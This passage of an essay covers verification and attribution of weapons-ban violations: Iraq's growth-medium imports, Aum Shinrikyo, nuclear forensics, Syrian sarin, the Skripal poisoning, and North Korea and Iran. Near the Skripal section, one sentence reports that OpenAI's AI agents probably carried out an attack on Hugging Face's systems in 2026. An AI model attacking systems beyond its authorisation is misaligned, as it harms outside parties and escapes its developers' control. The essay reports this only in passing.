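The reports still have some value. To fill in the forms, a government has to find out which laboratories it is responsible for, and its ministries have to talk to each other. A false report also gives investigators a statement to check if they ever get access to the sites. The Soviet reports were of little use for this because nobody had the right to inspect the sites.

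### Counting Iraq's growth medium

Iraq shows what inspectors can do when they have the right to inspect. It signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Security Council required it to. The Council also created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq told the commission that it had done only a little military research on germs.

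The inspectors could not refute this by looking at buildings. They visited Al Hakam, the main production site, as early as 1991, and Iraq said it was a factory for animal feed. Imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture that laboratories use to culture bacteria, exposed the programme. By early 1995 the commission had learned from suppliers and governments, reportedly with help from Israeli intelligence, that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the medium, mostly in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year.

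At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted nearly 200 years. The inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, so 17 tonnes were missing. The medium had also arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals buy it in small packages because it spoils once opened. Iraq claimed that rioters had destroyed some of it. In July 1995, after months of questions, it admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in quantity. It denied putting them into weapons until Hussein Kamel defected in August, and then declared that it had filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The commission oversaw the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

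Inspectors were using the material balance from nuclear safeguards, with a cruder measure of legitimate use. They didn't need to know the hospitals' consumption precisely, because an error of 50 or even 500 percent would not have explained the imports. The method works only for large programmes. An unexplained remainder of 0.01 percent of Iraq's imports, about four kilograms, would be too small to notice among the hospitals' ordinary purchases.

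The commission also had advantages that no treaty body is likely to get. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions, and could not legally refuse entry to any site. The inspectors still needed four years to prove that the programme existed. Afterwards, they could not confirm Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all its agents in 1991, because Iraq had worked in secret and kept few records.

### Could a small group do it?

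The Soviet and Iraqi programmes had state money and thousands of workers. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara, is the best test of whether a private group can develop biological weapons too. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to a billion. Its members included trained chemists, physicians and a former graduate student in virology, and it owned land where it could build laboratories.

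The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts to use biological weapons. From 1990 it tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed what it had produced from vehicles around Tokyo and elsewhere, apparently without harming anyone. In the summer of 1993 members released a liquid containing anthrax from the roof of their building in Kameido, Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody fell ill. Years later, scientists tested a preserved sample and found a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals and that is practically harmless to people.

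Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members about these efforts for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They found that the group had plenty of money but lacked practical skill, and that its leaders trusted loyal followers over qualified ones. The group also did little careful testing, so it learned of its failures mainly when its attacks killed nobody.

The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people, one of whom died years later. On March 20, 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo underground trains, killing more than a dozen passengers and staff and sending thousands to hospital. But the sarin was impure, and members had made it in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The sect had built a plant to produce tens of tonnes of sarin, but the plant never worked properly. If it had, the death toll might have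 been far higher.

The group was poorly hidden. Police had suspected it since 1989, when a lawyer working against it vanished with his wife and baby son, and a sect badge turned up in their flat. After the Matsumoto attack, detectives concentrated on a local man whose wife was among the victims. In late 1994 a police laboratory found traces left by sarin in soil near the sect's main compound, and a newspaper reported this on January 1, 1995. The police planned their raid for March 22, which turned out to be two days after the subway attack. They were slow partly because the sect was a registered religion and they feared being accused of persecuting it.

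Aum is therefore weaker evidence for the critics than its fame suggests. The group worked for five years in a country with capable police and escaped arrest, which confirms that a group can try in secret, or at least without interference. But Aum couldn't finish a biological weapon, and the Soviet Union, which could, needed tens of thousands of people to do it. The critics' second and third premises each hold for someone in this record, but no single actor fits both.

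One group's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. If so, one person succeeded where a rich sect had failed because he already had the skill and the germs from working in defensive research, which is a drawback of leaving such research legal.

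### Whether AI closes the gap

Aum mainly lacked expertise, and AI models can supply some kinds of it. Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chaired the treaty's August 2026 talks, opened them by citing recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse, though he also mentioned the benefits for medicine.

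These reports are less relevant to a group like Aum than they sound. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Although they were experts with a good laboratory, most of their designs did not work. Aum failed with germs that have been familiar for a century, so a lack of new ones was not its problem.

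Advice on practical problems would have helped it more. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked models and virologists questions about laboratory work that had gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialities, and models have improved a great deal since. But a written test doesn't show that a beginner with such a model could do the work, since the beginner would have to notice what had gone wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand.

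How much this matters depends on how many obstacles AI removes. Suppose a group has to get through five stages and has a 30 percent chance at each. It succeeds about 0.24 percent of the time. If AI raises its chances to 80 percent at two stages, it succeeds 1.7 percent of the time, which is still rare but seven times as often. With an 80 percent chance at all five, it succeeds about a third of the time. Current evidence suggests that AI helps with some stages, and it would be rash to assume that the rest will stay hard. If they don't, AI would weaken the ban more than it weakens nuclear controls, because a small group making biological weapons doesn't need an enrichment plant that others could find.

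### The lost protocol and the talks of 2026

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, the treaty's members tried to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept routine visits and allow short-notice investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the inspections would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. Daley says export controls were also in dispute. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members had to suspend their conference.

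The American objection was partly right, because inspectors on a routine visit to Biopreparat would have met the same coached staff as the visitors of 1991. But those visitors saw enough in a few days at each site to confirm their suspicions, and a right to return might have made the deception much harder to keep up. The United States rejected the protocol without offering a replacement, which left the treaty with no inspectors, as it had been while the Soviet Union cheated for most of the treaty's life.

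Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and it may propose legally binding measures. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group could not finish its report in December 2025. It met twice more in 2026, and by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text.

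That percentage is misleading because the group works by consensus, and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Partial agreement may therefore be useless here, unlike partial success in arms control itself. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over exports, in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep their right to refuse sales.

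The group has one session left, on December 7–11, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding." Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons, an obvious choice because its remit would cover investigations of alleged attacks. An agreement in December would give the treaty two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise technical help. The draft also proposes another working group to discuss verification.

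## Tracing a violation to its author

Inspectors try to find a violation before it does harm. Investigators trace an attack after it happens, so they protect people only if the next attacker expects to be traced. In that case, even if some people evade a ban and obtain the technology, the risk of being traced can deter some of them from using it in an attack.

Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a secret weapons programme in time. A cheat who expects to stay anonymous after using the weapon will hold back only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. If investigators also have a 60 percent chance of tracing the weapon after an attack, the total chance of identifying the cheat is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64 percent. The cheat still gains in the 90 percent of cases where nobody stops it, so the penalty must now be more than 0.9 / 0.64, or about 1.4, times the gain.

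The threat of being traced deters only people who have something to lose and expect to be punished. It does not prevent accidents, and a sect that hopes to end the world may not mind being blamed, though a government that supplies a weapon usually does. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, treats attribution as essential to holding governments responsible for nuclear weapons that they give to terrorists or fail to guard.

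### What a sample of uranium or plutonium can reveal

*Nuclear Forensics* (Mayer and Glaser, 2015) distinguishes forensics from attribution. Forensics measures the material, and attribution combines those measurements with police work and intelligence to determine where the material came from and who handled it.

A laboratory can learn how nuclear material was made and used by measuring its isotopes, the versions of an element that differ in mass. The proportion of uranium-235 shows whether uranium has been enriched, and a significant amount of uranium-236 means that at least some of the uranium has been inside a reactor. In plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 gives an idea of the kind of reactor that made it and how heavily the operator used the fuel.

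Impurities come from the ore, processing chemicals, and the wear of tanks and pipes. Their pattern can link natural uranium to a type of ore deposit, such as sandstone, and sometimes to particular plants. The material's shape may help too. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations*, the exact dimensions of an unused fuel pellet are often unique to one manufacturer.

Radioactive decay gives the material's age. Uranium-234 turns into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 246,000 years. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago somebody last purified it. For material a few decades old,

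age in years ≈ 355,000 × (thorium-230 atoms / uranium-234 atoms).

A sample with 56 thorium atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234 is about 20 years old. If the purification left some thorium behind, the sample will seem older than it is. Purifying the uranium again resets its measured age.

Age dating exposed a false declaration in North Korea in 1992, though the IAEA inspectors already knew whose plant they were testing. The government had reported separating plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant, and analysis of more than 800 plutonium particles gave production dates in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

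Tracing a sample of unknown origin is harder. Investigators can interpret a sample's age by itself, but an impurity pattern, like a fingerprint, helps only if they have another to compare it with. The IAEA encourages states to keep national libraries of the nuclear material they make, use or store. Mayer and Glaser wrote that systematic collections were still at an early stage, and that states regard much of the data as sensitive. Investigators therefore rarely get a direct match, and mostly work by ruling out one plant after another.

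When the library is incomplete, the one plant that matches a sample seems more likely to be the source than it is. Suppose 20 plants could equally well have made a sample, and investigators have data from only 12. They exclude 11, and the twelfth fits. If material from each of the eight missing plants had a one in ten chance of resembling the twelfth plant's by coincidence, the chance that the twelfth plant is the source is 1 / (1 + 8 × 0.1), or about 56 percent. That could direct an investigation but would be a poor reason to start a war. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Mayer and Glaser point out that a state planning an anonymous attack would choose material missing from every database, and that the states most willing to share data are the least likely to arm terrorists.

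According to the IAEA's guide, a laboratory can weigh and photograph a sample and identify its main isotopes from its gamma rays within 24 hours of receiving it. The laboratory can examine the material under an electron microscope within a week and should finish the slowest measurements within two months, though interpreting them can take longer. After an explosion, investigators have less to work with, because the heat destroys the material's original form and scatters what is left. Weapons experts can still learn from the debris what type of bomb it was and how sophisticated it was. American scientists confirmed the first Soviet test in 1949 using debris collected on airborne filters.

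### Smugglers and their sources

Most nuclear forensic work has been on smuggled material. By the end of 2013 the IAEA's database listed 2,477 incidents involving radioactive material outside official control. Only about 15 a year involved nuclear material, and laboratories had done full forensic investigations in about 60 cases.

Cases are easiest to solve when police catch the thief. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, taking a little at a time so the loss passed for normal waste. Police arrested him by chance at the local railway station, where he was with men who had stolen some batteries, and he admitted the theft. His confession established where the uranium came from and who had taken it, so investigators did not need to compare it with a library of samples.

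Police can also catch smugglers without finding the original thief. An undercover operation in Landshut, Germany, in June 1994 recovered less than a gram of highly enriched uranium and 120 fuel pellets, and a court sentenced several of the people involved, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. The enriched uranium was about 88 percent uranium-235, as were the 2.7 kilograms found in Prague later that year. The similar enrichment suggests a common source, though the IAEA warns that a single measurement is usually not enough to identify a sample.

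In August 1994, after an intelligence tip, German police arrested a man who had flown from Moscow to Munich with 363 grams of plutonium in his suitcase. The laboratory found that the plutonium had last been purified at the end of 1979, give or take six months. Its isotopes were consistent with a Russian type of reactor and ruled out the usual Western ones. The particles had different shapes, which suggested more than one production process. Even these detailed findings never fully explained the case, which involved people in Germany, Russia and Spain and led to a two-year investigation of the German foreign intelligence service's role.

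In May 1999 border guards in Bulgaria found 10 grams of highly enriched uranium in a lead container in a car boot. It was 72 percent uranium-235 and, unusually, 13 percent uranium-236. After nine months of analysis, scientists concluded that it came from reactor fuel that was originally 90 percent uranium-235 and had been heavily used and then reprocessed. Mayer and Glaser quote a description of this as the most thorough analysis of smuggled nuclear material ever made, but the work did not identify the original source or where the material had gone missing.

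### How often investigators identify attackers

Graham Allison of Harvard argued in 2006 that the United States should convince Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, that it could trace plutonium to his reactor, and that if a North Korean bomb went off in an American city, it would retaliate as if he had fired a missile. Mayer and Glaser doubt that forensics could support such a threat. A thorough analysis would probably take months, and events would overtake it. Even a conclusive match would not show whether a government had given the material away or lost it. Russia and the United States own more than 90 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium, so the material might have come from the country that was attacked. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) also considers the prospects for deterrence uncertain, and recommends that the United States stay vague about how it would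 respond.

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, think this debate gives too much weight to laboratories. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they studied more than 18,000 conventional attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators had identified the perpetrators of 40 percent of attacks that killed four people or fewer, and of 73 percent of those that killed more than 100. They had identified the perpetrators of 36 of the 37 attacks (97 percent) that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally.

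Lieber and Press explain the pattern by saying that governments search harder after worse attacks. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they credit intercepted phone calls, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies with identifying attackers. They argue that finding the terrorists' sponsor should then be easy, because a leader would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group he had worked with for years, and most such groups have one or two sponsors. They wrote that Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

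The 97 percent figure is less certain than it sounds. Even if the 37 attacks were a random sample, 36 successes would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 86 percent. Terrorists also often want credit for an attack, while a secret sponsor does not. Press replied to a similar question that the United States had firmly traced the attacks of September 11, 2001, to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. That shows investigators can identify a group without its help, but not that they can identify a silent sponsor.

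Past attacks may also be a poor guide to a nuclear one. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, accepts that a nuclear attack would probably be easier to trace because so few places could have supplied the material. But she notes that this assumes a state supplied it, rather than an individual like A. Q. Khan. The short list of suspects is also reliable only if outsiders know which states have nuclear material. Critics of partial bans worry about an undiscovered maker, who would not be on the list.

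The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) agrees that a deliberate handover is very unlikely but considers theft a more realistic danger. If terrorists steal the uranium, there is no sponsor to deter. A government that expected to be blamed for a theft might still guard its material better, and Mayer and Glaser think encouraging better security may be a more practical use of attribution than threatening retaliation.

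Lieber and Press therefore have a good answer to the fear that a known nuclear state would arm terrorists anonymously, but their argument applies less well to a lone expert. The FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, after first pursuing the wrong man.

### Sarin in Syria

The first obstacle to tracing chemical attacks in Syria was the mandate of the OPCW's fact-finding mission, which allowed it to establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but not who. For the town of Ltamenah, OPCW (2018) relied on witnesses, medical evidence and environmental samples. It concluded that an attack on March 24, 2017, very likely involved sarin and that one the next day very likely involved chlorine, but it did not name a culprit.

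In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack of April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, which killed more than 80 people. It also blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia vetoed three attempts to renew the body's mandate in October and November 2017, and the body closed. The OPCW's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later and published its first report, on attacks in Ltamenah, in April 2020 (OPCW 2020).

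Part of the evidence was an unusual compound of phosphorus and fluorine, an impurity left behind by Syria's method of making one of sarin's main ingredients. The OPCW regarded it as a marker of Syrian production. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the OPCW's team compared a sample from a munition used at Ltamenah on March 30 with the ingredient in Syria's stockpile and found a strong correlation.

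The team could make this comparison because Syria had declared a stockpile and given it up for destruction. The declaration was badly incomplete, but the surrendered stockpile provided the kind of reference sample that nuclear laboratories often lack. Even a partial ban therefore made what Syria had kept hidden easier to trace.

The match could not show who had used the sarin, since rebels might in principle have stolen some of the ingredient. But aircraft had dropped the weapons, and the rebels had no air force. The Times of Israel reported that the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" members of the Syrian air force were responsible. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said such attacks would have needed orders from the higher military command.

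The team has published five reports, four blaming Syrian government forces and one blaming Islamic State. They came out three to more than nine years after the attacks. The latest, in January 2026, blames the Syrian air force for an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. It is also the first for which Syria cooperated with the team, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026).

The Kafr Zeita attack took place about five weeks after the joint UN–OPCW body first blamed Syrian forces for using chlorine. Assad's government knew that investigators could identify it and carried on, presumably because it expected Russia to limit the consequences.

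### Identifying the poison and the poisoner

On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. A month later the laboratory's chief executive said it had not established where the poison came from. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identification and found that the agent was very pure, but did not name a country either.

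Identifying the agent narrowed the list of suspects, because few states were known to have worked on it, but could not rule out a state that had learned the chemistry for defensive research. The agent's purity made tracing harder, since investigators in Syria had relied on an impurity. Investigators also lacked a reference sample like the one Syria had provided, because no state had declared a stock of Novichok.

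The evidence against Russia came mainly from tracing people. In *Dawn Sturgess inquiry*, the British security minister, Jarvis, told Parliament that three agents of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had flown to Britain. Two of them went to Salisbury and put Novichok on Skripal's door handle. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman with no connection to Skripal, died of Novichok poisoning in July 2018.

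Britain publicly blamed Russia within ten days of the attack. A public inquiry into Sturgess's death took until December 2025 to conclude that President Vladimir Putin must have ordered the attack (Holden, 2025, *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*). Russia has always denied involvement. The inquiry could hear secret evidence in private, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Dawn Sturgess (Lord Hughes) Independent Inquiry*, so other governments may have to take part of the case on trust.

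Attribution can be much faster when the developer of the attacking AI investigates. In July 2026, within four days of Hugging Face disclosing an attack on its systems, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, established that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. But the Australian government did not learn until September of unauthorised access to one of its portals in June 2026.

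## What happens after a violation is found

Identifying a violator achieves little if nobody responds. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later ran the American arms control agency, raised this problem in *After Detection – What?* (1961). Experts were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé pointed out that detection deters violators only if they fear the consequences.

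### When detection is enough to deter

The larger the penalty, the smaller the chance of detection needed to deter a cheat. With a gain B, a penalty S and a chance of detection p, and if detection also costs the cheat its gain, cheating does not pay when

p > B/(B + S).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed only 10 percent to deter a violation. Inspectors who would catch just 11 violations out of 100 could therefore deter all of them, so a ban can work with a detection rate far below Merkle's 99.99 percent.

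This result depends on the penalty following automatically. Suppose the other states impose it only with probability q, and otherwise let the cheat keep its gain. The condition becomes

p × q > B/(B + S).

If the penalty is nine times the gain and a detected violation has a 20 percent chance (q) of being punished, the chance of detection (p) must exceed 50 percent to deter a violation. With the same penalty, if q is below 10 percent, even certain detection is not enough to deter one.

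Some gains also can't be reversed. A government that already has a bomb when other states find out will probably keep it, so the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain (p × S > B). If the penalty is worth 80 percent of the gain, a chance of detection above 56 percent is enough when detection cancels the gain, but even certain detection is not enough when it doesn't. A finished bomb may also reduce the penalty, because other states will hesitate to attack its owner.

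Finally, some leaders miscalculate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 instead of waiting until his enrichment plants were finished, and so brought on the war that exposed them.

### North Korea was caught early

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites fully until 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, but the inspectors' dust samples suggested that it had more. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

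In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation work. The waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history.

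The United States seriously considered bombing the North Korean site. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes William Perry, then defence secretary, as later saying that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it." South Korea had considered a raid as early as 1991. Instead, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor, its separation plant and the construction of two larger reactors under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil, and to improve relations. To stop the violation from growing, the two governments left it unresolved, putting off a full account of the plutonium North Korea had already produced until the power reactors were well advanced.

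The freeze lasted eight years. If the small reactor could have made about six kilograms of plutonium a year, the freeze kept North Korea from making about 48 kilograms, or six significant quantities. North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which would have made far more.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, blames both sides for the collapse. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he writes that the United States repeatedly delayed promised benefits, including sanctions relief, and that North Korea then broke the spirit of the deal by starting a secret enrichment programme. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running the programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the stored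 rods. It tested its first bomb on October 9, 2006.

The inspectors discovered the violation 14 years before that test, which should have been ample warning. Other governments lacked a response that they were willing to carry out and that would hurt North Korea enough. Seoul, the South Korean capital, is within range of North Korean artillery, and Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, quotes the American general Gary Luck's warning that after an air strike "they will be coming south." China would not support crippling sanctions because it did not want its neighbour to collapse.

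North Korea made the plutonium for its first bomb after announcing that it was leaving the treaty, whereas critics of partial bans expect evaders to finish in secret. Its enrichment programme fits their prediction better, because outsiders suspected it for years but first saw a working plant in 2010, when North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists.

### Which programmes sanctions stop

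Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the main effect of sanctions is to deter governments from starting nuclear weapons programs. From the late 1970s, American laws required penalties for states that sought nuclear weapons, which made the threat credible. Governments that depended on American trade or protection had too much to lose, so only isolated, inward-looking ones went ahead, and sanctions had little effect on them. North Korea, where sanctions seem to have failed, may therefore be a misleading example.

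Counting only the sanctions that are imposed could hide the success of those that are merely threatened. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to start a weapons programme and the threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. If the United States then imposes sanctions on the other four and stops one, its sanctions appear to fail three times out of four, although they have prevented or ended 17 of the 20 programmes.

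Miller tested the argument statistically on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had deterred new programmes but had not stopped those already under way. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he attributes most of the decline in interest in nuclear weapons to American policy, especially the threat of sanctions.

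That is good evidence against judging sanctions by North Korea alone, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Exporters of nuclear technology also began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s, and the two superpowers cooperated to keep other states from getting the bomb. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reviewers of Miller's later book suggest that both were further causes. If every country came under several new restraints at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

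Miller (2017) also argues, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, that a civilian nuclear industry makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover and sanctions more costly. Reynolds fears that people will hide forbidden work behind legitimate work. A civilian nuclear industry does provide cover and expertise for such work, but it also attracts inspectors, and a country that imports its reactors or fuel can lose that supply.

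Sanctions deter cheating only if a government can avoid them by complying. Their deterrent effect depends on the difference between the penalty for cheating and what the government expects to suffer even if it complies. If the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating but the government expects to lose eight times the gain whatever it does, the effective penalty only equals the gain, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 10 to 50 percent.

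Miller thinks the United States has weakened its own sanctions in this way. Iraq dismantled its forbidden weapons after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. The two cases differ, because NATO was intervening in a civil war and had no new complaint about Libya's weapons. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm may care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about why NATO intervened.

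### Iran's agreement and its collapse

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors then found that Iran had concealed imported uranium and enrichment experiments for years. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Iran kept building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2009 it disclosed another enrichment plant, which it had been building inside a mountain near the city of Qom.

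By the time Iran reached an agreement with six powers in July 2015, it had about 19,000 centrifuges. American officials estimated that it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. They called this its breakout time, although building the weapon itself would have taken longer.

The agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to an enrichment level of 3.67 percent uranium-235, which is enough for power reactors. Iran could keep about 6,000 centrifuges and use about 5,000 of them to enrich uranium. Officials estimated that these limits raised the time Iran would need to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb to at least a year. If inspectors needed a month to discover a violation and governments needed nine months to respond, governments could act before Iran had enough uranium, which would be impossible if Iran needed only three months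 to make it.

Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol and a procedure for settling disputes over access to suspicious sites within 24 days. That is much slower than a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, though uranium dust would be hard to remove in that time.

In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. The ISSF discussion notes that presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and then, in April 2021, began enriching uranium to 60 percent. In 2023 an American defence official estimated that Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb in about 12 days.

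Iran broke the 2015 limits openly, after the United States had broken its own commitments, and inspectors reported what Iran was doing. This differs from the usual picture of a cheat who evades inspectors. But with a breakout time of 12 days, even immediate detection would leave other governments hardly any time to respond.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on June 22, striking the enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom and nuclear facilities at Isfahan. The fighting stopped after 12 days.

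UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under an unusual rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement. If any party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany complained in August, and a vote to extend the relief failed. Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force.

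### What inspectors can see in late 2026

The strikes damaged the enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in late June 2025 because of the danger. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026), inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities. Another war began on February 28, 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites.

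Before the first strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade is done. Libnanews, in *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections* (2026), stresses that the figure is an estimate for June 13, 2025. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm how much remains or where it is. Even if inspectors account for 90 percent of it, the missing 44 kilograms would contain slightly more than one significant quantity.

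Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in November 2026 that his agency had been unable to keep track of this uranium for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Grossi could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. This failure of verification isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

Inspectors also don't know the exact location of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented them. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels near where Iran stores its 60 percent enriched uranium. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but can't show whether the plant contains uranium.

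An Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Grossi had said a month earlier that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild them. This suggests that the strikes set the programme back, but the evidence covers only sites that outsiders know about and can watch from above.

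### Did bombing Osirak drive Iraq underground?

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Reiter, a political scientist, argues that it caused no substantial delay and may have made the programme grow.

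One disagreement is over how much plutonium the reactor could have made if nobody had stopped the work. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the attack Reiter considers the best, gave an estimate far above the others. The table compares the estimates with the IAEA's significant quantity of eight kilograms.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
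| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

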